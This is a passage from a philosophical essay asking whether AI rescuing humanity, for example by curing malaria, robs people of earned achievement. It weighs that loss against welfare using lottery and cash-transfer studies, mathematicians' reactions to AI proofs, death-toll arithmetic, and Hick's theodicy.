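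A defender could answer that the researchers, too, have come across the tree before, and that people care about things they have lived with. That's true, but it is a reason to value attachment, and the researchers in the other history can be just as attached to their ordinary tree.

The comparison looks more favorable to narrative value if it includes human effort again. Suppose a chemist spent ten years making a compound for the malaria vaccine and died thinking she had failed. In one history, her compound later ends malaria and a meteorite ends dengue, which mosquitoes also carry. In the other, her compound ends dengue and the meteorite ends malaria. The two diseases do equal harm, and each history contains one cure from her work and one from the meteorite.

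It seems better for her compound to end malaria. This may be partly because she wanted to end malaria, but we can control for that as Velleman did, by giving her an equally strong wish to defeat dengue that she never acted on. It still seems better for her compound to end malaria. Velleman would say that this is because her bad years lead to the success she was working for.

But the comparison doesn't hold her achievement quite equal across the two histories. She knew what she was doing when she worked on malaria, but she helped end dengue by accident. On Bradford's account, competence is part of what makes a success creditable, so she deserves more credit for ending malaria.

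Other attempts to strengthen the example will probably have the same result. The preference is strong when one history gives people more credit for what they did, and weak when the credit is the same, as with the tree and the meteorite. This is good evidence that the complaint about rescue by AI is mostly about achievement and self-government. Plot may still have some value, and someone choosing between two otherwise identical rescues could reasonably choose the one with the tree.

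## Do people live worse when help comes unearned?

A reader who prefers the tree to the meteorite is judging a history from outside, and that preference is little evidence of how the people in it fare. A windfall could leave someone healthier, richer and more content, and still make her life look worse to a reader. Researchers have studied both how recipients fare and how outsiders rate a life, but evidence about one doesn't settle the other.

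According to the objection, people who receive unearned help will have less than if they had earned the same good themselves, though they won't necessarily be miserable. A direct test would compare people who worked for something with people who got it for nothing. The best studies of windfalls instead compare people who received money with people who didn't, so they test only whether unearned help does harm.

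### Money that nobody earned

In the fall of 2016, the economists Erik Lindqvist, Robert Östling and David Cesarini surveyed 3,334 people who had taken part in one of two Swedish lotteries between 1994 and 2011. Just over 400 of them had won at least 1.5 million kronor, in 2011 prices. Richer people usually report more satisfaction with life, but they may also be healthier or have better jobs, which makes the effect of money hard to isolate. A lottery makes this much easier, because luck decides who gets the money.

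According to the Swedish Institute for Social Research, winners of large prizes were more satisfied with their lives than people who had won little or nothing, and the difference hadn't faded ten years later. Most winners still had a significant part of the money by then, and many had cut their working hours. They also rated themselves slightly happier, but the difference was not statistically significant. Lindqvist, a professor at the institute, suspects that people answer a question about happiness based on how they feel at the moment, and a question about satisfaction based on whether they have "what you think you can demand of life".

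If he is right, the result is awkward for the objection. The loss in Velleman's lottery case was to a life as a whole, not to its individual moments. A winner who noticed such a loss should report it when asked about her life as a whole, but the windfall improved answers to that question. She may still have suffered the loss without noticing it.

There are two other reasons not to rely too heavily on the study. First, the money left winners with plenty of ordinary problems to work on. They were much more content with their finances, but no more content with their health or their relationships with friends and family. Second, few of them were probably in the biologist's position, since someone who buys a lottery ticket hasn't usually spent thirty years trying to get the prize by other means. The winners in Sweden are more like the farmer, who simply receives something good. A closer match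 to the biologist would be a man who has saved for decades to buy a fishing boat and wins one the week before he can pay for it.

Cash transfers to poor households come closer to a rescue from hardship. *A systematic review and meta-analysis of the impact of cash transfers* (McGuire, Kaiser and Bach-Mortensen, 2022) combined 45 studies covering 116,999 people in low- and middle-income countries. After an average of two years, recipients reported well-being 0.13 standard deviations higher than people who got no transfer (95% confidence interval 0.09 to 0.18) and mental health 0.07 standard deviations better (0.05 to 0.09).

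These effects are small. If scores follow a bell curve, an effect of 0.13 puts the average recipient ahead of about 55% of the people who received nothing, rather than 50%. Larger transfers did more good, whether size is measured in absolute terms or relative to what people earned before. So the average effect is probably modest more because the payments were small than because getting them free did any harm.

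A windfall might also make the recipient's neighbors unhappy. In an earlier version of the review, McGuire, Kaiser and Bach-Mortensen (2021) looked at people who lived near recipients but received nothing themselves. Two studies found that they fared worse, but the average effect was close to zero. Few researchers had followed anyone for more than five years, which is a short time for seeing whether a society slowly loses its sense of purpose.

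Romero et al. (2021) come closest to comparing conditional and unconditional help. In their meta-analysis, transfers raised psychological well-being by 0.115 standard deviations in poorer countries and by 0.067 in rich ones. They attribute part of the gap to poorer countries' greater use of gifts of assets and unconditional cash transfers. These have larger effects than programs with conditions, such as requiring parents to keep their children in school or take them to a clinic.

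The programs with conditions did worse, though one might expect them to do better if people gained more from help that they had done something to get. This is weak evidence against the idea that free help is worse for people, because sending a child to school to keep a payment isn't much like earning a living and may feel more like supervision. The programs also differ in other ways, such as how much they pay. The comparison doesn't address the biologist's complaint.

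### How outsiders rate a life

Velleman and his critics rely on their own reactions to invented lives. In the three studies in *End Effects of Rated Life Quality*, Diener, Wirtz and Oishi (2001) instead asked other people how desirable various invented lives were. The participants largely ignored how long a life lasted and gave great weight to how it ended.

Participants rated a wonderful life that ended abruptly as better than the same life with some mildly pleasant years added. The psychologists named this the James Dean effect, after the film star who died in a car crash at 24. Participants also rated a terrible life as more desirable when it had some extra years that were still bad, but less so. This is the Alexander Solzhenitsyn effect, after the Russian novelist who survived Stalin's labor camps.

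Both of the participants' ratings moved with the average value of a life's years and opposite to the total, so neither fits the idea that a life is worth the sum of its years. Suppose a wonderful life has thirty years worth 9 each, for a total of 270. Adding five years worth 6 each raises the total to 300 but lowers the average from 9 to about 8.6. If a terrible life has thirty years worth −9 each, for a total of −270, adding five years worth −4 each lowers the total to −290 but raises the average to about −8.3.

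So Velleman was right that people don't judge a life by adding up its moments. But the James Dean effect is also a reason to distrust these judgments. If it were advice, anyone with a wonderful life should hope to die before things become merely nice. Nobody would wish that on a friend, which is Kauppinen's test, so people seem to be rating the life as a story, much as Feldman suspected.

Even if we take the ratings at face value, the findings don't clearly favor the objection. A history that ends with the defeat of malaria ends very well, so judges who care mostly about endings should rate it highly no matter who supplied the cure. They might rate it lower if thousands of comfortable, uneventful years followed, though each of those years would be good for the people living in it. Diener and his colleagues varied how pleasant the last years were but did not vary whether anyone had earned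 them.

A poll on whether people want AI to solve the world's large problems would have the same limits. Suppose nine out of ten respondents said they would rather see human researchers beat malaria. That would show what they prefer, but not that anyone would be better off if human researchers did it. Their answers might also change if they were told how many more children would die while the researchers worked.

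### Seeing yourself as the hero

In 1949, the mythologist Joseph Campbell described a plot that he found in legends around the world, in which a hero leaves home, overcomes great difficulties with the help of others and returns changed. In *Seeing Your Life Story as a Hero's Journey Increases Meaning in Life* (2023), the psychologists Rogers, Chicas and colleagues reduced this plot to seven elements: a protagonist, a shift in circumstances, a quest, allies, a challenge, a transformation and a legacy. They wrote a 21-statement questionnaire to measure how closely people think their own lives follow the plot.

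Rogers and his colleagues gave the hero's journey questionnaire to 592 Americans, chosen to match the country by age, sex and ethnicity. People who scored one standard deviation higher on it averaged 0.74 standard deviations higher on a measure of meaning in life. That is a very strong relationship for psychology, but part of it comes from asking nearly the same thing twice. One statement in the questionnaire is "My life has a clear objective", and the measure of meaning also includes a question about whether people have goals that keep them going. The figure fell to 0.42 after the psychologists allowed for nine related traits, such as grit and autonomy.

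To test whether the story itself makes a difference, the researchers ran an experiment with 381 people. Some answered prompts that led them to retell their lives as a hero's journey, while the others wrote about neutral features of their lives, such as objects in their homes. The first group then gave ratings that were 0.22 standard deviations higher for meaning and 0.26 higher for flourishing than the second group's. The effect was about the same whether or not people had found their lives meaningful the day before.

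The study took participants about fifteen minutes, and nothing in their pasts changed in that time. They felt better because they described the same events differently. This is encouraging for the biologist, who could presumably do the same, but it gives little support to narrativism, which is about how the events of a life actually connect. If anything, the experiment suggests that people can partly repair a sense that their lives have lost their storyline by retelling them. It doesn't show whether the repair lasts, because participants rated their lives right after writing.

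The hero's journey also allows for unearned help. One statement in the questionnaire is "I am supported by others", so people who receive more help score higher. *Being Conscious of One's Own Heroism* uses Campbell's longer list of stages to analyze stories that people wrote about themselves, and that list includes "Supernatural aid" and "Rescue from without". The story still works if a god rescues the hero, as long as the hero has a quest.

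The AI's cure would hurt the biologist because of that proviso. She would still have allies and would still be wiser than she was at the start, but the cure would take away her quest and most of the legacy she hoped for. The farmer's quest may be to bring up her daughter, which the cure would help her do.

### Going back to work without the machine

Lottery winners and aid recipients get money, not finished work. In *Human-generative AI collaboration enhances task performance but undermines human’s intrinsic motivation*, Wu, Liu and colleagues (2025) studied people who had AI help with the work itself, in four online experiments with 3,562 participants in total. Some participants used ChatGPT for one task and then did another alone, while others did both without help (Fortune, 2025). One of the tasks was to write a performance review for a subordinate.

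People did better work with the AI, but did no better afterward on their own. Working alone again, they felt more in control than before, but they were also more bored and less motivated to do the task for its own sake. Wu and her colleagues think the AI had left people feeling disconnected from their work, because they didn't feel fully in charge of what it produced.

The experiments suggest one way that a rescue could do harm later. After seeing an AI cure malaria, the biologist might find it harder to care about explaining how the cure works, even though that job is still open to her. But the experiments used short tasks, such as writing a performance review for an online study, and being bored by the second of two such tasks is very different from losing interest in a life's work or losing a reason to live.

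Other researchers have found similar harms where people cared more about the work. *Better Technology, Worse Motivation*, by Chen, Gong and colleagues, describes an experiment in which AI sped up professional illustrators' early gains in quality but sharply reduced the benefit of continued effort. *Designing human and generative AI collaboration* reports that workers can be less satisfied and do worse work when they play only a passive part in the early, creative stage. Better writers may suffer more from being left out, which fits the biologist's case, since people with more to contribute lose more when they aren't needed.

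Evidence from students is mixed. In *Validating the AIM–N*, a study of a questionnaire for university students, those who used AI more often were more likely to feel that their assignments were pointless (a standardized effect of about 0.30), but they valued learning no less than other students did. Causation could also run the other way, because students who already think an assignment is pointless have more reason to use AI for it.

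Several experiments on language learning found that AI increased motivation. *Effects of generative artificial intelligence on students' learning motivation* describes one in which Iranian students of English who had lessons with ChatGPT became more motivated and wrote more accurately than a control group. In another, Chinese university students used Duolingo and similar tools for eight weeks and became more motivated, less anxious, and felt more in control.

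One likely reason for the difference is that the students in Iran and China still had to learn English themselves, even though the AI made it easier, whereas ChatGPT could write much of a performance review by itself. If so, people's motivation suffers when a machine replaces their effort and may grow when it makes their effort more effective. An AI that handed over a finished malaria cure would replace the biologist's effort, while one that helped her fix her own vaccine would not, though that might take longer.

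### What mathematicians say they lost

Mathematics is the closest real example so far of the biologist's case, because in 2026 AI solved problems that particular people had spent years on. On September 8, OpenAI announced that its models had settled the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations that describe how fluids flow. Quanta Magazine's *Is AI the End of Math As We Know It?* (2026) describes a talk in Berkeley two days later by Ken Ono, a mathematician who had left academia for an AI company. He told about 150 students and researchers that they might be graduating into a profession that no longer existed. They were angry and interrupted him on every slide.

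A few days after that, Aaronson (2026) wrote in *The Age of Wonders and Terrors* that he expected never again to prove a theorem "because I’m actually needed to prove it". Any theorem he still proved would be for enjoyment or edification. His 13-year-old daughter joked that if she wanted to be a mathematician, she had about two more weeks. He no longer knew what to tell his graduate students about their careers.

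In *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis*, Aaronson (2026) recalls a dinner on November 19 at which someone asked whether a proof of the Riemann Hypothesis was still several years away. He advised against being sure, and woke up the next morning to the news that an AI had found one. Three days later, Anthropic and OpenAI each released a proof that VP and VNP are different, an algebraic relative of the P versus NP problem. Aaronson then wrote about drinking wine in his kitchen. He said he wasn't sad, only "thirsty", and he drank to life. He also prayed that the "terrifying rollercoaster" would end in a world his children would be glad to live in.

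Most of this is fear about what comes next, whereas the biologist feels that AI has spoiled her past thirty years. People whose own problems were solved can tell us more about that feeling.

In *On OpenAI and Quantum Parallel Repetition*, Yuen (2026) describes a problem he spent a couple of years on as a young researcher. Players who share quantum particles have to win many copies of a game at once, and he wanted to know how fast their chances shrink as the number of copies grows. In 2016 he proved that they shrink at least at a certain slow rate. He thought the true rate was exponential, which is much faster, and always meant to come back and prove it, but OpenAI's AI proved it last summer.

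Yuen writes that the years of struggle taught him that he could solve hard problems, and that he "wouldn't want to trade that experience for anything". He is in awe of the new proof and gratified that it starts where his paper left off. He worries about what happens once AI has answered the handful of questions he loves, because "it's not so easy to find a favorite problem". He doesn't regard his past work as superfluous, but he had already proved something that the AI built on, so he had more reason to value his work than the biologist does.

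Dana Moshkovitz's situation is closer to hers, because an AI proved the Unique Games Conjecture before Moshkovitz could. Her nine-year-old son told her she had got "cooked". Her husband, Aaronson, guesses that she is feeling every possible emotion, and he mentions two comforts. One is that she always believed the conjecture, though many of her colleagues doubted it, and now knows she was right. The other is that everyone else in the field is in the same position.

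The second comfort suggests that some of the grief in mathematics may be about rank. If the AI had wronged her by making her efforts pointless, it wouldn't help that it had done the same to hundreds of other people, since that would only make the total loss larger. It does help if part of what hurts is falling behind her colleagues, because the AI has overtaken them too. A biologist could feel that kind of grief just as strongly if a human rival had beaten her to the cure.

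In *The fall of the theorem economy*, Bessis describes setting aside his most original paper to finish a more tedious one, which used a definition from the first to settle a classical conjecture. He writes that the tedious paper "permanently elevated my symbolic status as a mathematician". But he thinks his real contribution was the new language, and that theorems were what the profession knew how to reward. On this view, an AI that proves theorems takes over the work that earns recognition and leaves mathematicians the more valuable work of creating new language. They may not keep that work for long, though. Moshkovitz noted that the proof of her conjecture "invents a completely new bizarre code".

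For others, the loss is more about connection with other people. In *The Dark Night of Mathematics*, Hampshire compares mathematics to the Talmud, a conversation that has gone on for thousands of years. Someone who learns an old theorem retraces the steps of the person who first found it. Hampshire imagines a future in which any theorem you set out to prove already has a hundred wonderful machine-made proofs, and mourns what would be lost. *Even more on AI and math* describes a smaller loss of this kind, when an AI solved one of the writer's own open problems. The answer was useful, but the proof gave little intuition and was so hard to read that finding another one seemed easier. The writer cared about the problem and was "unsatisfied" to see it end that way.

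### What they say they gained

Some mathematicians are pleased with AI. Baker (2026), in *Some late-night thoughts on AI and the future of research in mathematics*, calls it "a fantastic tool" and has used it to prove new theorems and write software. He adds that this is how it looks to him at this stage in his career. That qualification matters because Baker and Yuen had their struggles and successes before AI arrived, and Ono's audience in Berkeley may not get the chance. Baker also thinks mathematicians should work out what needs protecting rather than argue over whether AI is good or bad.

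Willison (2026), a programmer who writes about AI, quotes an account of the hopes that the mathematician Terence Tao described in June. Tao expects large collaborations in which people do the creative parts and machines do most of the technical grunt work. Moshkovitz likewise thinks mathematics could become "heavenly" for people with ideas that an AI can check and carry out. But by late November, the researchers behind the new spanning tree algorithm were reporting that the main ideas came from the AI and that they themselves did the checking.

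Braverman (2026), in *Owning Mathematics When Proofs Are Cheap*, gives a reply that doesn't rely on limits to AI's abilities. He points out that most theorems have no direct use, so they matter because people decide they do. If someone invented alchemy, nobody would accuse appraisers of cheating for lowering the value of gold the same day. Now that proofs are easy to produce, mathematicians can likewise put more weight on insight, the sport of solving problems or the joy of the craft. He doesn't think their years of training are wasted, because those years gave them the judgment to make such choices.

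This may well preserve mathematics as a human activity, but it can't be copied in medicine, because a malaria vaccine matters for what it does for patients, whatever biologists decide to value. Theorems are also partial examples of rescue at best, since nobody's life depended on a proof about quantum games.

All of these people chose to write about their feelings or to talk to a reporter, so their accounts can't show how common each reaction is. Three computer scientists are surveying their colleagues about how one of the field's main conferences should change, but not about grief.

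In *My Optimistic Vision for 2050*, Aaronson describes a future in which AI does all the important work, and he agrees that something would be lost. But he asks how many people are needed for that work today. Most people already find meaning in family, community, art, music and food, he argues, so perhaps the remaining few "should just get over ourselves". He would accept such a future "in a heartbeat". His answer is more credible because he is one of those few and would lose something himself. However, he is comparing that future with the "realistic alternatives", and someone who expects those to be terrible can readily accept even a large loss, so his willingness doesn't show that the loss would be small.

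## How much can a better story weigh against suffering?

Aaronson can accept the loss for himself, but someone who wants humanity to refuse or postpone a rescue has to weigh that loss against other people's pain. Many critics of the objection think people's welfare obviously matters more than a good story. In their view, a history in which people beat malaria themselves may be better, but that wouldn't justify leaving a child sick with it.

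### Three ways to put welfare first

On the strictest version of this reply, narrative value never counts against relieving suffering, because it is the wrong kind of reason. We would be alarmed if an ambulance driver considered whether arriving later would make her patient's recovery more moving, even if she decided not to delay.

The hardest cases for the strict version involve small amounts of suffering. Suppose a girl has worked on a jigsaw puzzle for a week and is crying over the last twenty pieces. Her father could finish it in two minutes, but he lets her struggle a little longer because finishing it herself will mean more to her. He doesn't seem to be doing anything wrong. A defender of the strict version can answer that he is acting for the girl's own good, and limit the rule to cases where one person suffers for another's story. But suppose a researcher has spent thirty years on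 a cure for hay fever, and an AI company holds back its own cure for an afternoon so that she can release hers first. Some people sneeze for a few extra hours, and it is hard to believe that the company has wronged them.

A more moderate view is that narrative value counts, but only a little. Bradford's home bakers give up time to do something themselves, but few would give up their health for it. This view allows the afternoon of hay fever but seems to rule out a long wait for a malaria cure. But if a better history is worth a little to each of ten billion people, the total might exceed the value of one child's life. Anyone who holds this view has to accept that trade or explain why the small benefits can't be added together.

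In the remaining version, narrative value only breaks ties. That explains why someone might prefer the tree in the laboratory's courtyard to the meteorite, and no patient has to suffer for that preference. Yudkowsky, who wanted people in need rescued as fast as possible, asks about the Minds in nearly these terms in *Amputation of Destiny*. He asks which future people would like "if we have both options" and nobody has to make a heroic sacrifice.

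But exact ties almost never happen. If one extra sneeze settles the matter, narrative value decides almost nothing, and the company was wrong to wait an afternoon. Treating near ties as ties would avoid this, but it would let a good story outweigh a few sneezes, which is the moderate version again. A tie-breaker is more useful when people are uncertain. If two plans for ending a disease look equally fast and safe, and one gives human researchers a larger part, that is a good reason to choose it.

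The moderate version handles the small cases best. Malaria is a better test of whether it can handle grave ones.

### Twenty years of malaria

Suppose an AI could end malaria today, and people could end it unaided in twenty years. Malaria killed an estimated 610,000 people in 2024, the latest year with an estimate, according to the World Health Organization's *New tools saved a million lives from malaria last year* (2025). If the number stays the same each year, 20 × 610,000 = 12.2 million people would die during the wait.

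To compare this with what waiting would protect, suppose that ten thousand researchers (an invented number) have built their careers around ending malaria, and that each would lose as much from the AI's cure as the biologist does.

| Delay | Deaths | Deaths per researcher |
|---|---|---|
| 20 years | 12,200,000 | 1,220 |
| 1 year | 610,000 | 61 |
| 1 month | about 51,000 | about 5 |
| 1 day | about 1,670 | about 1 for every 6 researchers |
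| 1 minute | about 1 | about 1 for every 8,600 researchers |

A twenty-year wait would lead to 1,220 deaths for each researcher whose work it kept from becoming pointless. It is hard to imagine the biologist accepting even one death for that purpose.

The assumption of a constant death toll is crude. If people were on course to end malaria in twenty years, deaths would probably fall over that time, and a steady fall to zero would halve the total to 6.1 million. But deaths could also rise. WHO reports that resistance to the main drugs is growing and that the world spent $3.9 billion on malaria in 2024, less than half of its target for 2025. In October 2026, allAfrica's *WHO Warns Africa Off Track On Malaria Goals* reported that climate change and shrinking donor funding were also threatening progress. Twenty years may be optimistic for people working unaided.

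Most of the dead would be small children. WHO's *Malaria* (2025) attributes 579,000 of the year's deaths to its African Region and says about 75% of them were children under five. That is roughly 434,000 children a year, or 8.7 million over the wait.

Suppose the farmer's daughter dies in the third year. Someone who supported the wait would have to tell the farmer that a safe, free cure existed and that people withheld it so that humanity could find its own. Waiting for the sake of the story doesn't lower anyone's risk. A regulator who delays a drug for testing has a much better justification, because the tests might have shown that the drug was dangerous, so the delay protected the same children it put at risk. Likewise, in Bostrom's model of when to launch a superintelligence, waiting is worthwhile only while safety work lowers the risk of disaster fast enough to make up for the people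 who die in the meantime.

Waiting would also damage the story. If the biologist's vaccine ended malaria in the twentieth year while the AI's cure sat in a locked cabinet, her work would have mattered only because someone kept the cabinet locked. The history of malaria would have to include that decision and the 12.2 million deaths that followed. A defender of the objection could instead ask people never to build the AI. That would look less cruel, but if people could have built it and chose not to, the same children would still die for the sake of the story.

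Shortening the delay to a month still leaves about 51,000 people dead, so the verdict doesn't change. But if factories needed a month to make the doses anyway, human researchers could spend it checking the cure and planning how to deliver it, and their involvement wouldn't cause any more deaths.

The verdict does change when the hardship is minor. Waiting a month for a human cure for hay fever seems fine if the researchers care a lot about finding it. Waiting twenty years is more doubtful, because hundreds of millions of people have itchy eyes every spring, and many would reasonably ask for the AI's drug now. The company could give it to anyone who asked, but then the researchers' work would be unnecessary.

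### The people watching and the people suffering

A reader can enjoy the history of a long struggle against malaria because she doesn't have the disease. The philosopher T. M. Scanlon describes a similar case in *What We Owe to Each Other* (1998). During a World Cup match, equipment in a television station's transmitter room crushes Jones's hand and gives him painful electric shocks. The station can free him only by stopping the broadcast for fifteen minutes, and the match has an hour left. Scanlon thinks the station should rescue Jones at once, however many people are watching, because no single viewer loses anything comparable to an hour of such pain.

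If an AI's cure caused only an aesthetic loss, people who wanted to postpone the cure would be in the viewers' position. The biologist has more at stake, since what she loses is part of her own life. But she wouldn't feel the fevers that the wait prolonged, and her loss is much smaller than a child's death.

Writers on religion have made a similar distinction. *Evil and the limits of theology* mentions Ivan Karamazov, the character in Dostoevsky's novel who insists that no final harmony could justify the cruel suffering of even one child. It also describes how the philosopher Marilyn McCord Adams separates God's goodness to the world as a whole from God's goodness to each person in it. She argues that a defense of God must do more than show that the good in the world outweighs the evil. By her standard, someone who says that history would be better if humanity waited would still have to show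 what the wait does for the farmer's daughter.

An adult who has malaria may refuse the AI's drug for herself, even if her only reason is that she wants to be cured by a vaccine that humans developed. She may not refuse it for her neighbor, and even her freedom to refuse it for herself has limits, because a mosquito that bites her can carry the parasite to someone else. If a village votes 900 to 100 to wait, the 100 should still get the drug. A unanimous vote wouldn't settle the matter either, because most of the people malaria kills are too young to vote.

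Parents do refuse treatment for their children, but they are supposed to do it for the child's sake, as when an operation is too risky. A defender could say that the farmer's daughter would also benefit from growing up in a world where humanity had beaten malaria by itself, but she would get that benefit only if she survived to grow up.

### Hick on why God allows suffering

Philosophers of religion have long asked whether any good could justify allowing suffering that one has the power to end. A theodicy is an attempt to show that a good and all-powerful God could be justified in allowing it.

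In *The Problem of Evil*, Hick (1963) says skeptics assume God should make the world as comfortable as possible, like a man building a cage for a pet. He believes God made the world for "soul-making", in which free people develop by struggling with real difficulties. To support this, he imagines a world without pain, where a murderer's knife turns to paper and a falling mountain climber floats unharmed to the ground. Nobody would need to work, and there would be no science, because the laws of nature would keep changing to protect people. Courage would have no point without danger, and kindness couldn't develop if nobody needed help. Hick concludes that for building character, this would be "the worst of all possible worlds".

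Hemmingsen (2019), in *Soul-making and social progress*, quotes a further claim from Hick's later work, that virtues people earn through hard choices are more valuable in themselves than virtues God could have given them ready-made. Hick offers no argument for this and calls it a basic value judgment. It closely resembles the claim that an earned success is worth more than a windfall, but it is about virtue. Hick also thinks this value is large enough to help explain diseases, including malaria.

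However, Hick is explaining why God might allow malaria, not telling people to leave it alone. In his view, relieving other people's suffering is one of the ways souls grow. Hemmingsen replies that if people in a world without disease would fail to develop, then doctors have a reason not to create such a world. Hemmingsen considers the answer that ending disease is fine if humans do it but not if God does, but rejects it because the people who come afterward would have equally little to struggle against.

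Hemmingsen means this as a criticism of Hick, but it also makes Hick's argument much less useful to a defender of the deus ex machina objection. Once malaria is gone, nobody can show courage in facing it, whether an AI or the biologist found the cure. Waiting twenty years would give people more chances to show courage, but so would withholding the biologist's vaccine.

The usual replies to Hick are that there is too much suffering, that much of it is the wrong kind, and that it falls on people too unevenly. Earp, in *God and the Problem of Evil*, accepts that some hardship builds character, and compares three ways a parent could set up a playroom. The first room has thick pads on everything, endless ice cream and a large television. The second has ordinary toys, including a bat that one child might use to hit the other. In the third, the parent sometimes poisons the children's food. Hick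 gives a good reason to prefer the second room to the first, but malaria is like the poison in the third. Earp adds that a child who dies of cancer can't complete the growth that was supposed to justify the disease.

Hick admits that hardship sometimes leads to resentment, fear and the "disintegration of character". He concludes that soul-making must continue after death, and that only a great enough future good could make it all worthwhile. Someone who wants to delay an AI's cure can't promise the farmer's daughter anything like that.

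Hick also explains why some suffering seems to serve no purpose. In his view, if everyone knew that people suffered only as much as their souls required, nobody would try to help them. According to EBSCO's *Evil and the God of Love by John Hick*, he thinks the mystery of excessive suffering is good for soul-making. Whether or not this excuses God, suffering is valuable on this account partly because it moves people to relieve it, so the account would be an odd reason to leave a cure unused.

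Hick also says that if the world did not contain its present trials, "it would have to contain others instead". His argument is therefore compatible with ending malaria, as long as people still have other difficulties to face.

### What a defender can still say

A defender of the objection can reply that the story is part of welfare, as Velleman holds, so it is a mistake to weigh one against the other. If Velleman is right, the biologist's loss is a loss of welfare, and nobody can dismiss it by saying that welfare comes first.

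That is correct, and it counts against the strictest version of the reply. But if stories are part of welfare, the children's stories count too. A girl who dies of malaria at three loses every project she would have taken up. On Kauppinen's formula, she loses decades of events that could have had narrative value, while the biologist loses the result of one pursuit and can begin others. Because 12.2 million deaths are at stake, narrative value itself favors the rescue.

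A better answer for the defender is that the loss may last. The Independent quotes Bostrom's suggestion that we should ask about the best trajectory instead of the best state, and a trajectory includes everyone who will live later. Suppose that each person who dies of malaria during the wait loses 60 years of life. The total is 12.2 million × 60 = 732 million years. Now suppose that 130 million people are born every year for the next 10,000 years, or 1.3 trillion people. Dividing 732 million years among them gives about five hours each. So if inheriting a rescue harms each of them as much as losing five hours of life would, waiting causes the smaller total loss.

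This is the strongest argument for letting people die to protect the story, and its arithmetic is sound. Its weak point is the five hours. People don't seem to lose anything by inheriting a rescue from strangers, as the end of smallpox suggests. Studies of people who received unearned money haven't found such a loss either, though they cover years, not centuries. A lasting loss is more plausible if machines take over nearly everything, but making children wait for a malaria cure wouldn't prevent that.

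Scanlon's case is also a reason to doubt that small losses add up in this way. If a trillion viewers can't justify leaving Jones on the floor for an hour, a trillion people who each lose the equivalent of five hours may not be able to justify a child's death. Some philosophers disagree and would let Jones wait if the audience were large enough. But future people might not want the benefit on these terms. Yudkowsky says we shouldn't assume even the future would prefer "that another chunk of pain be paid into its price". Many people would be horrified to learn that 12.2 million people had died so they could inherit a prouder history.

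### Ending the worst hardships first

A defender of the objection who no longer argues for delaying the malaria cure can still propose a compromise: AI ends grave hardships such as disease and hunger and leaves other problems to people. This resembles Earp's room with the bat. The farmer's daughter lives, and the biologist can still do difficult, useful work, though it will have to be different work.

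The line between grave and minor hardships would be hard to draw. Malaria is clearly grave and a slow bus service clearly minor, but chronic back pain, infertility and loneliness are harder to place. The people who have a problem are usually the best judges of whether they want help with it. Someone with a bad back can choose to find her own exercises while her neighbor asks the AI. But people can't choose separately when they share a problem. If a town votes to design a bridge without AI, the bridge might collapse and hurt someone who voted against doing so or was only passing through.

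People would also know that the machine could solve the remaining problems whenever they let it. Some of their work would amount to the "cute little roles" that Yudkowsky dismissed. Such work seems less hollow when people themselves choose to exclude the machine, as chess players do when they ban computers from tournaments. But a chess game matters mainly to the people who play and watch it. If a town's engineers spend two years designing a water system that an AI could have designed in a day, everyone in the town waits longer for clean water.

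Bostrom mentions a more limited arrangement, in which the machines withdraw only from certain zones and people choose whether to enter. Outside those zones in his solved world, tiny robots could take a climber who fell on Everest safely home to bed, much as Hick's climber floats to the ground. In a zone without rescue, she could die. In *Book Review*, Alexander asks what should happen if she falls into a crevasse there and, as she lies dying, shouts that she regrets her choice and wants to be saved. He suggests people would need to agree beforehand on a safe word or some other commitment. He then asks whether the law should allow zones with no safe word, and leaves it as a tough question.

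A safe word would remove some of the danger, since most climbers who fell would use it, but the climb would still be real. Mountaineers today carry radios and accept help when it can reach them, and few people think this means they didn't really climb. A stricter zone could keep the machines out but let human rescue teams in. Climbers would then risk help coming too late, and the rescuers would have work that saved lives.

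If the climber would lose only the authenticity of her climb, people should rescue her, even though she asked them to ignore her shout. She can then say truthfully that she didn't finish the climb. Her request resembles one in the *Odyssey*, where Odysseus has his crew tie him to the mast so that he can hear the Sirens sing, and orders them not to untie him however much he begs. The crew are right to obey him, but their refusal keeps him alive and he can be grateful for it afterward, whereas the climber would die if people ignored her. She also made her promise before she knew what lying in the crevasse would be like.

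Alexander considers going further, with farming villages where people go hungry if the corn doesn't grow, and simulated lives in which someone becomes Napoleon and forgets that any other world exists. That person would also forget their safe word, so they couldn't use it. He points out that the real Napoleon's France was full of starving peasants and smallpox victims, so the designers of a simulation would have to make sure its peasants felt nothing or had also volunteered. The farming villages have a similar problem, because children born there would never have agreed to go hungry. Parents could give up rescue for themselves but not for their children, so a child with malaria should still get the cure.

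Somebody would have to make laws about questions like the climber's. Alexander notes that Bostrom says little about politics, and suggests that politics might be another source of meaning in a solved world, since people would still disagree about such questions.
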